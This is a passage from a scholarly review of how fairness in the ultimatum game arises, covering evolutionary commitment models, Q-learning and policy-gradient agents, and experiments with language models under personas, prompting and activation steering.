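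A tough responder never gives in. A population of tough responders and proposers who comply with the last demand can keep out low-offering proposers together with undemanding responders, however long the game lasts. It cannot always keep out low-offering proposers together with complying responders. As long as every offer is half the pie, complying responders earn as much as tough ones, so they can become more common.

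In simulations with fairly strong selection, equal splits were more common when games were short. Longer games usually make cooperation easier in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the ultimatum game they also give proposers more time to profit after a responder gives in. A remembered refusal therefore helps the responder only if it predicts further refusals.

### A taste for revenge

Selection may also act on people's preferences, while people choose how to satisfy them. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this "indirect" approach in 1992. They assumed that proposers can recognize a responder who enjoys taking revenge for a low offer. Such responders receive better offers, so the taste for revenge spreads even though acting on it costs money.

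In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) object that every responder would gain by pretending to be vengeful. In their model, proposers know how many group members are vengeful, but not which ones. Revenge can still be advantageous if the group is small.

In one example, the pie is 40 units, proposers can offer 20 or 1, and a group of 20 people contains five who are vengeful and 15 who care only about money. Everyone plays everyone else in both roles, and offering 1 earns a proposer the most. Someone who cares only about money has 14 opponents who accept this offer, and earns 546 units as a proposer and 19 as a responder, for a total of 565. A vengeful person refuses offers of 1 and so earns nothing as a responder, but has 15 opponents who accept, for a total of 585. The vengeful person earns more because each refusal costs the proposer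 39 units, and nobody proposes to themselves.

In a group of N people, the vengeful person's lead is 40 − N units, so vengeful people become more common in any group smaller than 40. Once they make up about half of the group, low offers no longer earn more than fair ones, and everyone offers 20. Huck and Oechssler prove that fair offers also prevail in a large population if it consists of small groups that split when they grow too big.

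In Huck and Oechssler's model, willingness to refuse can evolve even if nobody knows which individuals have it. But the model explains only refusals of very small offers, because refusing gives an advantage only if the offer is less than 1/N of the pie, where N is the size of the group. Refusing a fifth of the pie therefore requires a group of four or fewer. Human responders often refuse such offers, and people have rarely competed only within groups that small. The model also assumes that proposers know how many vengeful people their group contains, which Huck and Oechssler admit is demanding.

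Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, apply the indirect approach to people who sometimes play the ultimatum game and sometimes a dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. The model assumes that people have the same preferences in both games. They evolve a strong desire to repay good or bad treatment, but little concern for equality as such.

### Anger as a commitment

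In the 1988 book *Passions within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can commit people to an action, as Schelling's contracts do. Someone angry about a stingy offer would rather refuse than take the money, so their threat to refuse is credible without an outside penalty. If other people can tell who gets angry, they have a reason to treat that person better. Frank applied the same reasoning to feelings that make people trustworthy. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating is a more attractive partner, even though guilt sometimes costs them money.

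Akdeniz and van Veelen think this explains human refusals better than the usual accounts of how cooperation evolved. *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, a review of 36 models, classifies the mechanism of Nowak and colleagues as reputation. Akdeniz and van Veelen prefer to call it commitment, because reputation is only one way proposers might learn who will refuse.

One rival explanation relies on population structure. If relatives often interact, or groups compete, selection can favour helping others even when this harms the helper. But refusing an offer harms both players, and an equal split does not increase the total they share. Selection can favour spite under some conditions, but general spite is inconsistent with how people return money in trust games. These models also do not usually produce a dislike of inequality that makes people generous when they are ahead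 and hostile when they are behind.

If people refused low offers because they disliked inequality, it should not matter who caused the inequality. But Akdeniz and van Veelen point to an experiment by Blount in which responders treated low offers from a computer differently from low offers made by the person who would benefit. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, refusals depended on what else the proposer could have offered. If refusals evolved to influence proposers, they should depend on whether the proposer had a choice.

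Akdeniz and van Veelen also reject repetition as an explanation. Repeated prisoner's dilemmas reward cooperation because both players earn more from it. If two people take turns as proposer in an ultimatum game, each earns as much over time by taking nearly the whole pie on their own turns as by sharing it equally every time. This argument is weaker if the same person is always the responder, since that person has a clear reason to hold out for more.

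There is a strong case against a fixed dislike of inequality, but a weaker one against repetition, because people who learned to bargain with familiar partners could also have learned to care whether a low offer was deliberate. Another argument for commitment is that it also explains why people return money in trust games.

### From visible refusals to commitment

Even if refusal evolved because others could see it, it is not necessarily a commitment. A responder who has ten games left and faces proposers who talk to each other may refuse an offer of 1 out of self-interest, then accept the same offer in the last game, whereas a committed responder would refuse it both times.

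The models of Nowak and colleagues and of Akdeniz and van Veelen cannot distinguish these two kinds of people, because each individual keeps the same threshold for life. In the first model, refusing a low offer can itself benefit the responder, because it keeps an acceptance from becoming known. In the second, informed proposers already know the threshold, so the responder gains nothing from a single refusal and benefits instead from being someone who refuses. Only the second model requires commitment in Frank's sense.

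Adaptive learners and agents that can commit behave differently when nobody will learn of a refusal. In a 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, responders raised the lowest offer they would accept when later proposers could see their record, but it stayed above zero when nobody could. The students in Avrahami and colleagues' experiment lowered theirs near the end of 100 rounds. So some refusals are strategic, but others continue when they can no longer bring better offers. Commitment predicts this second kind, but habit or a taste for revenge that evolved in small groups would also produce it.

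Commitment also works only if proposers can tell who is committed. A responder would earn the most by looking ready to refuse and then accepting any offer. If such responders became common, proposers would stop trusting the signs, and truly committed responders would lose their advantage. A record of refusals is harder to fake than an angry face because each refusal costs the responder money. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite experimental evidence that, even without such a record, people can predict with some success who will refuse. Recognition doesn't have to be perfect, since a threshold can raise a responder's overall earnings even if it only sometimes brings a better offer.

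Even when individuals are committed to their thresholds, the population still adapts. If proposers stopped learning about thresholds, each individual in these models would keep refusing low offers, but those with lower thresholds would earn more and leave more offspring. Evolved commitment therefore lasts only as long as it increases a responder's average earnings. An agent that commits deliberately, by contrast, adopts its policy because it foresees how the other side will respond.

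### What kept thresholds below the extreme

Few people insist on much more than half the pie, even though responders should keep demanding more if visible refusals raise offers. One explanation is that proposers often don't know a responder's threshold. Suppose a fraction s of proposers know it and meet any demand that leaves them something, while the rest offer a fraction d of the pie. A responder with threshold d earns d in every game. One who demands nearly the whole pie succeeds only with informed proposers and earns about s on average.

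Suppose proposers know a responder's threshold in a share s of their games and otherwise make the usual offer, d. A responder then earns more by demanding nearly everything than by accepting d if s is greater than d. An equal split can therefore last only if s is less than half. If s is 0.3, a usual offer of 0.2 is too low to last, but an offer of 0.4 can. This simple calculation leaves out noise, and a population that changes in small steps may never discover the extreme demand. Still, it shows that limited information can support moderate offers without a rule against demanding more than half.

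Total income creates no pressure to return to equal splits in these models, because everyone plays both roles. A person who gives away 0.9 as proposer and receives 0.9 as responder earns the same overall as someone who always splits equally. Someone who was always the proposer would keep only 0.1, with no income as a responder to make up for it.

Proposers may also commit. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that if responders could see the most a proposer was willing to give, and adjusted their thresholds to it, the advantage would return to proposers. They think the structure of the game makes commitment easier for proposers, and they expect this to keep thresholds from exceeding half, though they do not model it. Outside the laboratory, proposers can often choose their partners as well, so a responder known to demand 90% may receive no offers.

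## Q-learning and policy-gradient agents in the ultimatum game

Roth and Evev's simulated responders gave each strategy credit only for the payoff it had just earned, so they could not learn that refusing an offer might bring a better one later. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, can take later gains into account. Two Q-learners that play each other repeatedly usually settle on an equal split, provided they give future payoffs enough weight and the proposer can see the responder's last demand. Policy-gradient agents end at the low offer in a simple two-offer game, though sometimes too slowly for anyone to observe.

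### One step of Q-learning

A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning what it knows about its situation, and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total payoff, now and later, from taking action a in state s. The learner usually picks the action with the highest entry in its current row, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. After each round it updates the entry it used:

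Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[payoff + γ × (highest entry in the next state's row)]

The learning rate α sets how far one round can move the estimate. The discount factor γ sets the weight of future payoffs. When γ is 0.9, a payoff one round away counts for 90% of its value, and a payoff two rounds away counts for 81%.

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to an ultimatum game with a pie of 1. The proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chooses its threshold from the same three numbers. The state is the previous round's offer and threshold, so each table has nine rows. In the main runs, α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01.

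Suppose that the proposer has long been offering 0.3 to a responder with a threshold of 0.3. It keeps 0.7 in every round, so the entry for this offer has settled at 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. Now the responder raises its threshold to 0.5 and the offer fails. The payoff is 0, and the next state is "offer 0.3, threshold 0.5". If the best the proposer can do from there is to split equally ever after, the highest entry in that row is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The update gives

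0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 6.75

An equal split is still worth only 5, so the proposer would offer 0.3 again if it returned to the old state. But the refusal has moved it to a different row of its table, where it may have learned to offer half. In one set of runs with more exploration, pairs in this state moved straight to an equal split more than 70% of the time. So a single refusal can change what the proposer does while barely changing its estimate of what low offers are worth.

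### Two learners who keep meeting

Zheng and colleagues let each pair play 100 million rounds and then averaged over the next 1,000. With the settings above, about 85% of offers and thresholds were 0.5 and nearly all the rest were 0.3. These figures mostly reflect the share of runs that settled on each outcome, because a pair rarely left either outcome once its preferences had formed.

Learning had two phases. During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the players dropped combinations that led to refusals, along with the overgenerous offer of 0.8. Three combinations survived: equal offers to responders who demanded half, low offers to responders who accepted them, and equal offers to responders who would have accepted less. The last disappeared in the second phase because proposers found they could offer less. Responders who received low offers tried demanding half, and the pair then either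 moved to the equal split or returned to the low offer.

A short calculation shows when holding out is worthwhile. Take a responder that stays in that role, and let l be the low offer. Accepting l forever is worth l/(1 − γ). Refusing once and receiving half from then on is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better if

γ > 2l

With a low offer of 0.3, the discount factor must exceed 0.6 for holding out to be worthwhile. The simulations by Zheng and colleagues came close to this threshold, with the fair and low outcomes equally common for that offer at γ = 0.6 and α = 0.12. With γ fixed at 0.9, nearly all choices were fair when the low offer was 0.1, about 80% were fair when it was 0.25, and the two outcomes were about equally common when it was 0.45. The two cases with evenly split outcomes satisfy γ = 2l exactly, where l is the low offer. That may be partly luck, since the calculation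 leaves out exploration and assumes that the proposer gives way at once, but it supports the view that responders hold out here because doing so increases their long-run reward.

The learning rate matters too, as another comparison in the same study shows.

| Learning rate α | Discount factor γ | Where the pair ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly an equal split, sometimes the low offer |
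| 0.1 | 0.1 | The low offer, which the responder accepts |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | An unstable mixture, including equal offers to responders who would accept less |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything and proposers choose almost at random |

When α is 0.9, the refusal in the worked example cuts the proposer's entry from 7 to 4.75, below the 5 that an equal split is worth. One accidental refusal then outweighs long experience, and the proposer may offer half to a responder that has already resumed accepting 0.3. Past experience needs enough weight to keep behaviour steady, but a responder's reason to refuse comes from the weight it places on future payoffs.

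Zheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that the pursuit of long-term reward is enough to explain human fairness, without reputation, spatial structure or other outside influences. In their model, the responder has a fixed partner who sees its last threshold, which already gives it something close to a reputation. The same is true in their runs on a ring of 50 players, which were over 80% fair, because each player keeps separate tables for each of its two neighbours. They also compare their learners with people, noting that the learners would refuse offers below 20% about four times in five. This figure describes thresholds that proposers seldom test, because nearly every offer succeeds once a pair has settled.

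The result also depends on which offers are available. By the calculation above, a responder that already receives half should hold out for 0.8 if γ exceeds 0.625 and the proposer would give way after one refusal. Responders don't do this because they abandon the 0.8 threshold early, when most offers fall below it. A proposer facing randomly chosen thresholds earns 0.33 on average from an offer of 0.5, compared with 0.23 from 0.3 and 0.20 from 0.8. The starting point therefore favours moderate offers, as in the models of Gale and colleagues and of Roth and Erev. With only three possible offers, the result doesn't show whether learning favours exactly half or moderate offers in general.

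### What the proposer can see

*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used the same three options, learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate, with each player in a fixed role. In one version, the proposer's state contained only its own last offer. When both players cared only about money, fairness disappeared and both settled on 0.3.

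This result is the most informative in these studies because only the proposer's information differs from the version in which about 85% of choices were fair. A proposer that remembers only that it offered 0.3 has one row for both acceptance and refusal, so it can't learn to offer more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. Each refusal lowers its estimate for that row only a little, as in the worked example, and a responder that has to refuse many times to get a better offer soon loses more than it can gain. The result agrees with the models of Nowak and colleagues, in which refusing benefited responders only if proposers could find out about it.

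Zhang and colleagues also added a reward for fairness itself, a bonus r that both players receive whenever their payoffs are equal. Each player keeps one Q-table for money and another for the bonus, and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two, with weight ω on the fairness table and 1 − ω on the money table. When both players have the bonus and the proposer sees the responder's last threshold, raising r or ω increases the share of equal offers from about 85% to nearly 100%.

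Responders' thresholds don't rise or fall steadily with ω. With a bonus of 0.2, responders mostly demand 0.5 when ω is 0.2, mostly accept 0.3 when ω is 0.5, and mostly demand 0.5 again when ω is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues describe the middle case as forgiveness towards a fair proposer that occasionally makes a low offer by accident. Responders become strict again at 0.8 because the rule for awarding the bonus counts two payoffs of zero as equal. If a responder accepts an accidental offer of 0.3, its immediate weighted reward is 0.3(1 − ω). If it refuses, both players get nothing and the responder earns 0.2ω. Refusing therefore gives the higher immediate reward once ω exceeds 0.6, which lies between the settings of 0.5 and 0.8 where the responders behaved differently.

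Giving only the responder a fairness objective was also enough to produce fair offers. In the version where the proposer sees only its own last offer and cares only about money, raising the responder's bonus and its weight moved both players from 0.3 to 0.5. These responders resemble the vengeful people in Huck and Oechssler's model because their preferences make refusal worthwhile even when it brings no later gain.

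*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design by Wu and colleagues (2025). Players on a two-dimensional grid raise, lower or keep their current offers and thresholds instead of choosing them from a list, and two sensitivity factors set the size of the changes. Fairness increased when the two factors were unequal, and it was higher than among players who imitated each other. Low learning rates and high discount factors again helped. The review gives only the direction of these effects, not the settings or the final split. It also calls the choice of state an open problem for this line of work and notes that other learning models could produce the same patterns.

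### Thresholds and answers to an offer

In all these Q-learning studies, the responder fixes its threshold before it knows the offer. If it demands 0.5 and the proposer offers 0.3, it cannot lower its demand and accept. The rules thus commit it to its threshold, but only for that round.

A responder could instead see the offer and then choose, using a table with a row for each offer and separate entries for accepting and refusing it. Suppose the responder gives no weight to the future and has a learning rate of 0.1, and that its entries for an offer of 0.3 start at 0.2 for accepting and 0.8 for refusing. Each refusal earns nothing and multiplies the refusal entry by 0.9. After 14 refusals that entry is 0.18, so the responder starts to accept the offer, and the acceptance entry climbs towards 0.3. If a proposer makes this offer only by exploring, about once in 300 rounds, the change takes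 about 4,200 rounds. The entries for low offers stay the same while nobody makes such offers, whereas a population's responses to them can drift.

A threshold learner has a weaker incentive to accept low offers. If one offer in 300 is 0.3 and the rest are 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 earns only 0.001 more per round than a threshold of 0.5. But a Q-learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, however small the difference, so even 0.001 can change its choice. Drift depends on learners responding weakly to weak incentives, so it does not stop the short-sighted learners in the table above from ending at the low offer, even though they choose thresholds in advance.

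When agents meet repeatedly, a refusal can affect later offers under both designs. A responder that sees an offer of 0.3 loses 0.3 by refusing it, but it may still learn to refuse if this brings an offer of half in later rounds. The condition is again γ > 2l. Fair splits between learners who keep meeting therefore show that the later gains from refusing can outweigh the immediate loss under either design. To show that trial and error alone sustains refusal, a study would need responders that see each offer and proposers that never learn how a particular responder behaved before. None of these Q-learning studies tests that case.

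Publishing the threshold can also hurt the responder. If the threshold is private, a responder who accepts an offer of 0.5 doesn't reveal whether they would have accepted 0.3. In the model by Zheng and colleagues, the proposer sees immediately when a responder's threshold drops to 0.3, and cuts its next offer.

Responders can adapt without estimating payoffs. In *The Social Ultimatum Game*, Chang, Levinboim and Maheswaran simulated six players who repeatedly choose whom to make an offer to. Each player compares the offers it receives with a threshold, which then moves part of the way towards those offers. With a pie of 10 and initial thresholds of 5, the group stayed close to equal splits over 100 rounds if players adapted slowly and rarely tried lower offers. When they adapted faster and tried lower offers more often, some came to accept 4. This could become much more likely if a newcomer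 made one very low offer to each of the others, then undercut them in small steps, especially if the newcomer itself adapted slowly. A patient proposer can therefore lower what these responders accept, which might not work on a responder that estimates the value of refusing.

### From reinforcement to the replicator equation

Some reinforcement learners follow the replicator dynamics, the same equations that describe imitating populations. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Borgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a version of Bush and Mosteller's psychological learning model converges to these dynamics in a continuous-time limit.

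The reason is easiest to see in a simple rule of this type. A player uses action k with probability pₖ. After using it and receiving a payoff u between 0 and 1, the player increases pₖ by hu(1 − pₖ), where h is a small step size, and reduces the probability of every other action j by hupⱼ. Action k therefore gains hpₖuₖ(1 − pₖ) on average from the rounds in which the player uses it, and loses hpₖpⱼuⱼ on average from the rounds in which the player uses j. Adding these up gives

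average change in pₖ = hpₖ(uₖ − U)

where uₖ is now the average payoff from action k and U is the player's average payoff overall. This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares. A single learner's chance of making a high offer then follows the same path, on average, as the share of high offers in a large population.

The link weakens when the learning rule departs from these assumptions. Ianni shows that propensity learning of the kind Roth and Erev used follows replicator-type equations only up to an error term. Large learning steps can weaken the link further. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* finds that in a class of congestion games, where players compete for shared resources, the replicator equation always converges, while the standard exponential weights algorithm almost inevitably becomes chaotic as its steps grow. The Q-learners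 of Zheng and colleagues also respond to the previous round and count future payoffs, and the replicator equation for a single game includes neither. Their fair splits are therefore not an example of the drift that Gale and colleagues described.

### Policy gradients in the two-offer game

Policy-gradient algorithms shift the parameters behind an agent's choice probabilities in the direction that raises its average payoff. They underlie much of modern deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables. When the parameters are turned into probabilities with softmax, a common method, the algorithms come close to the replicator equation but do not match it. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the update for each action contains an extra factor, the action's current probability. An action that has become rare therefore recovers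 slowly, even if it would now pay well. A one-line change to the algorithm removes this factor, so that the updates follow the replicator equation.

The minigame of Gale and colleagues shows what the extra factor does to bargaining. As before, x is the probability of the high offer and y the probability that the responder would accept the low one. The responder's average payoff is

V = 2x + y(1 − x)

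Let the responder's parameter be θ, the log-odds of accepting, so that y changes by y(1 − y) for each unit change in θ. The learning signal is then

dV/dθ = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

The factor 1 − x appears again, so this signal too fades as low offers disappear. This holds on average whether the responder commits to its answer in advance or waits for the offer, because a responder that waits learns nothing about low offers in rounds without one. Doing the same for the proposer, and converting both signals into changes in probability, gives

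x′ = x²(1 − x)²(2 − 3y)

y′ = y²(1 − y)²(1 − x)

In the replicator version, neither x(1 − x) nor y(1 − y) is squared. High offers are less safe in the long run, even though the responder's signal is weaker, because the proposer's learning slows down more than the responder's.

Suppose nearly all offers are high, and let ε be the small share that are low. Under the replicator equation, ε shrinks at the rate (2 − 3y)ε, which is exponential decay. The total of all future low offers is therefore finite, so y can stay below two-thirds and high offers can last forever. Under the policy gradient, ε shrinks at the rate (2 − 3y)ε², so it falls only as 1/t, where t is time, and the total of low offers grows without limit, like log t. The responder eventually receives enough low offers to push y past two-thirds, however slowly it learns from each one. Low offers then become profitable, and the pair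 moves to the subgame-perfect outcome from every starting point at which both players sometimes choose each action.

The time this takes varies enormously. The following quantity stays constant along any path, which makes it possible to calculate how far high offers spread before they retreat:

−1/x + ln[x/(1 − x)] + 2/y + 1/(1 − y) − ln[y/(1 − y)]

If x starts at 50% and y at 30%, the replicator equation leads permanently to high offers. Under the policy gradient, high offers rise to 94% and then decline. If y starts at 10% instead, low offers first fall to about one in 24 million. Reaching that point takes more than a billion steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so anyone watching an ordinary training run would conclude that the pair had settled on the high offer.

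Programmers often add a small reward for randomness, called an entropy bonus, to keep a policy-gradient agent exploring. This bonus can also determine which player gets the better deal, because it can make the high offer stable. With a bonus of 0.05 times the entropy of each player's choice, the two-offer game has a stable state in which nearly all offers are high and the responder would refuse about half of low ones. The bonus pulls the responder's probability of refusing a low offer back towards a half, as unbiased noise does in the model of Gale and colleagues.

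### Networks that bargain, and learners that look ahead

Experiments with deep reinforcement learning in bargaining have mostly used richer games. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one network makes offers and another decides whether to accept them. When the agents trained against copies of themselves in a single-issue game, offers started low and then moved towards fair amounts, which raised the chance of acceptance. The simpler models show the same early pressure on proposers. But bargaining could continue after a refusal, so responders gave up much less by refusing than they would in the ultimatum game. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a responder would keep refusing a final offer.

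*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) studies gradient learners in the ultimatum game. The proposer offers either $5 or $2 out of $10. The responder always accepts $5, and its only parameter is the log-odds of accepting $2, so its learning signal contains the same factor as the derivation above.

The agents also try to influence how their opponents learn, which is called opponent shaping. An agent using LOLA, the best-known method, predicts its opponent's next learning step and adjusts its own behaviour to make that step more favourable to itself. The look-ahead rate is the size of the predicted step. For instance, a responder can work out that refusing offers of 2 more often will push the proposer towards offering 5. LOLA assumes that the opponent is a simple learner, which is false when both sides use LOLA. COLA instead trains a pair of update rules until each correctly accounts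 for the other.

At low look-ahead rates, every method that Willi and colleagues tried led to the offer of 2. This fits the derivation, because agents that look ahead only slightly behave much like ordinary policy-gradient agents. At a high rate, only COLA consistently reached the equal split. Looking ahead was not enough to reach it consistently because the proposer also looks ahead and can try to teach the responder to accept.

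These agents need to know each other's payoffs and parameters, which few real bargainers do. The game is nominally played once, but the same two agents adjust to each other throughout training, so a refusal can still influence later offers. The responder also cannot ask for more than half. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) uses the same two splits, 5–5 and 8–2, as its candidate solutions. Because a responder can do no better than an equal split, one that shapes its opponent fairly looks the same as one that would have taken nearly everything if it could.

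## Language models as proposers and responders

Unlike the agents in the previous section, a language model starts with some idea of a reasonable split. It has been trained on a large amount of human writing, some of which describes the ultimatum game and how people play it. Models therefore tend to offer close to half and refuse low offers from the first round, before they have learned from any payoffs. In a simulation with 300 pairs of agents, average offers then fell from 40% of the pie to 27% over ten rounds. In other splitting games, where neither side could refuse, training on payoffs made every model family tested greedy.

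### Three sources of a refusal

A model may refuse an offer of 10 units out of 100 because people in its training text refuse such offers. Such imitation needs no experience of the game. The model may also refuse because its prompt gives it a persona or an instruction, such as to play a fair-minded person. Or it may have learned to refuse because refusing increased its winnings, either earlier in the same conversation or during training that adjusted its parameters according to those winnings.

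In the evolutionary models, adaptive learning means learning from payoffs alone. Imitation and instructions can still affect this learning by supplying the thresholds from which it starts. Gale and colleagues assumed that people bring these thresholds from everyday bargaining, and Roth and Erev took them from their subjects' first two rounds.

A model's refusals should differ depending on their source. Imitated refusals should appear in a single game with no history, and they may copy human quirks that earn nothing. Refusals that come from a persona should change when the persona does. Learned refusals should depend on what earlier refusals earned, even if the prompt's wording stays the same.

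### Playing once, with no experience

In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a written profile based on a real respondent to the World Values Survey, with details such as age, education, income and religion. In a single round, proposers offered 41.0 out of 100 on average, almost exactly the human mean, and responders refused low offers much more often than high ones. The agents had no earlier rounds to learn from, so their refusals must come from the training text, later fine-tuning or the profiles.

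*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in earlier work, models rejected low offers unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximizers. How closely their behavior matched people's varied with the model and the prompt.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives better evidence of imitation. The study put models into a sad or disgusted state, then asked them to accept or reject every possible offer below half, for pies of several sizes. Most models rejected more offers than they did in a neutral state, as sad or disgusted people do in experiments. Payoffs cannot explain the difference, because a sad responder gains no more by refusing than a neutral one does. The study suggests that the models may have learned the pattern from descriptions of this much-studied game.

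Generous offers by models need not be a response to the risk of refusal either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. People give more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, probably in part to avoid refusal. The model already gave nearly half without that risk, so the risk would explain little of an even offer it made in the ultimatum game.

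It is less clear whether this generosity comes from the original training text or from the later fine-tuning that makes a model helpful and polite. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compares both versions of Llama-3-8B in the prisoner's dilemma, measuring which action the model favours at each layer. In the version without fine-tuning, the tendency to cooperate rises to about 0.99 and stays high. In the fine-tuned version, the last layer shifts back towards the selfish action. Fine-tuning thus weakened a tendency to cooperate that the model had already learned from text. This result covers one small model in a different game, but the ultimatum studies make no such direct comparison.

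### Greedy, fair and selfless agents

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned each agent a greedy, fair or selfless persona. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have replaced all six, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

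Some agents answered directly, and others reasoned step by step first. The rest used theory of mind, writing down their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Each model played ten games for each combination of nine persona pairs and five ways of reasoning, which made 450 games per model and 2,700 across all models.

The players had $10 to divide, and a refusal led to another round, up to five rounds in total. Only a refusal in the fifth round left both players with nothing, so refusing earlier carried little risk and the game was closer to haggling than to a true ultimatum.

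Fair proposers and fair responders agreed in every game. Greedy proposers ended up with 60–64% of the pie on average, leaving responders 36–40%, roughly what an ordinary human proposer offers. The study's original analysis of whether agents followed their personas included combinations of persona and strategy that never occurred. In the version corrected in October 2026, agents nearly always chose a strategy that fit their persona. Greedy proposers, for example, opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, but the splits they treated as greedy were mild.

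Such a persona is also much less binding than a commitment. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to open by claiming at least 70% of the pie and a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60%. Two agents committed to those demands would never agree, but greedy pairs reached a deal in 93.7% of their 300 games.

Yadav and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning for cooperation keeps the greedy agents moderate. They acknowledge that they did not test models without fine-tuning and so cannot rule out the original training text as the cause. The prisoner's dilemma result suggests that the training text is at least as likely to be the cause.

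In a further analysis that allowed for similarities between games, Yadav and colleagues found that the apparent benefits of prompting for theory of mind mostly disappeared, while the effects of personas largely remained. Two of the six models, o3-mini and the Qwen model, reason at length before they answer. The proposals from o3-mini were the second closest to what the researchers expected of human players, after GPT-4o's, and the Qwen model's were the second furthest. For the shares that responders accepted, o3-mini fit those expectations worst of all. The study therefore gives little reason to think that reasoning models as a group refuse more or less than others. A cleaner test would switch reasoning on and off in the same model and count refusals.

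### Moving the threshold from inside and outside

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with steering, which directly changes a model's internal activity. They used Llama-3.3-70B as the responder and gave 40 agents offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. Steering requires access to a model's weights, which is one reason even recent studies of this kind use older open models.

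One method trains a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates accepted offers from refused ones. Pushing the activity along that direction changes which offers the model accepts. Another method adds to the prompt six worked examples of accepting or refusing offers, with reasons.

| Method | Lowest offer the agents usually accepted, out of 100 |
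|---|---|
| No intervention | about 30 |
| Altruistic persona | 10, the lowest offer tested |
| Worked examples with reasoning | from about 10 to about 40, depending on how many of the examples accept |
| Steering with a probe | from 30 to 60, depending on strength and direction |

Each agent here only answers offers and never learns from what it earned, so none of these shifts is adaptive learning. The worked examples show that a model will raise or lower its threshold simply to match the answers already in its prompt. In a repeated game, a responder that refuses more often after earlier refusals may therefore be copying its previous answers, whether or not those refusals increased its earnings.

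Fan and colleagues treat acceptance as a sign of altruism, but a responder who cares only about money would also accept every offer. Their probe was trained to distinguish acceptances from refusals, and acceptance alone does not show the responder's motive.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the opposite relationship in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the model's internal activity under a generous persona and a selfish one in the dictator game, and built a steering direction from the difference. In the ultimatum game, steering in the generous direction raised both offers and the lowest offer that responders would accept, while steering in the selfish direction lowered both. Steering barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not just push all numbers up or down.

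The two results are compatible if "generous" means different things in each. A responder given an altruistic persona has a reason to accept 10, because it has been told to put the other player first. The direction from the dictator game seems closer to a rule of equal division, since some of the internal features behind it promote words such as "split" and "equal". A player who follows that rule offers half and expects half. A responder that is selfish in the sense of ignoring the rule accepts low offers, as standard theory predicts. Telling a model to be selfish so that it holds out for a good deal might therefore have the opposite effect.

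### Wording, stakes and opponents

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Fan and colleagues also asked their agents to choose between a sure 50 tokens and an even chance of winning a prize that varied in size. Without a persona, agents began to gamble once the prize reached about 125 tokens. Calling the agents "barely risky" changed nothing, but calling them "slightly risky" made them gamble for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens, less than the sure 50. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that, in sequential prisoner's dilemmas, a refined prompt cut the rate of one of GPT-4o's choices from 0.95 to 0.02, while the rates of two other choices hardly changed.

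Yadav and colleagues reworded their ultimatum prompts and found no significant effect. Their agents all had explicit personas, which may have made the wording matter less. If an agent refuses offers because of its persona, its refusals can be stable while the persona stays in the prompt but disappear when someone edits the persona.

The effect of stakes is hard to study because the models do not get paid. Raising the pie from $10 to $10,000 changes a number in the prompt, and a model that then refuses less often may be imitating what people do. The model's payoff changes only if training rewards it in proportion to its winnings.

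Who made the offer should also matter, as it did in Blount's experiment with offers from a computer. Fan and colleagues varied the responder's persona, as did Yadav and colleagues, but neither study varied what the responder knew about the proposer's identity. Even if a model did react to that information, imitation could explain it, because Blount's result is also in the published literature.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

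Guan and colleagues also ran a repeated game in which 300 pairs played ten rounds each. The average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. The refusal rate climbed to 19.0% (57 of 300 pairs) in round 7, then fell to about 2% by the end.

Guan and colleagues describe this as consistent with repeated experiments on people. The models resemble people in the first round, but their offers then fall much more than offers did in the four-country experiment or among the students in Jena, who also kept meeting the same few partners.

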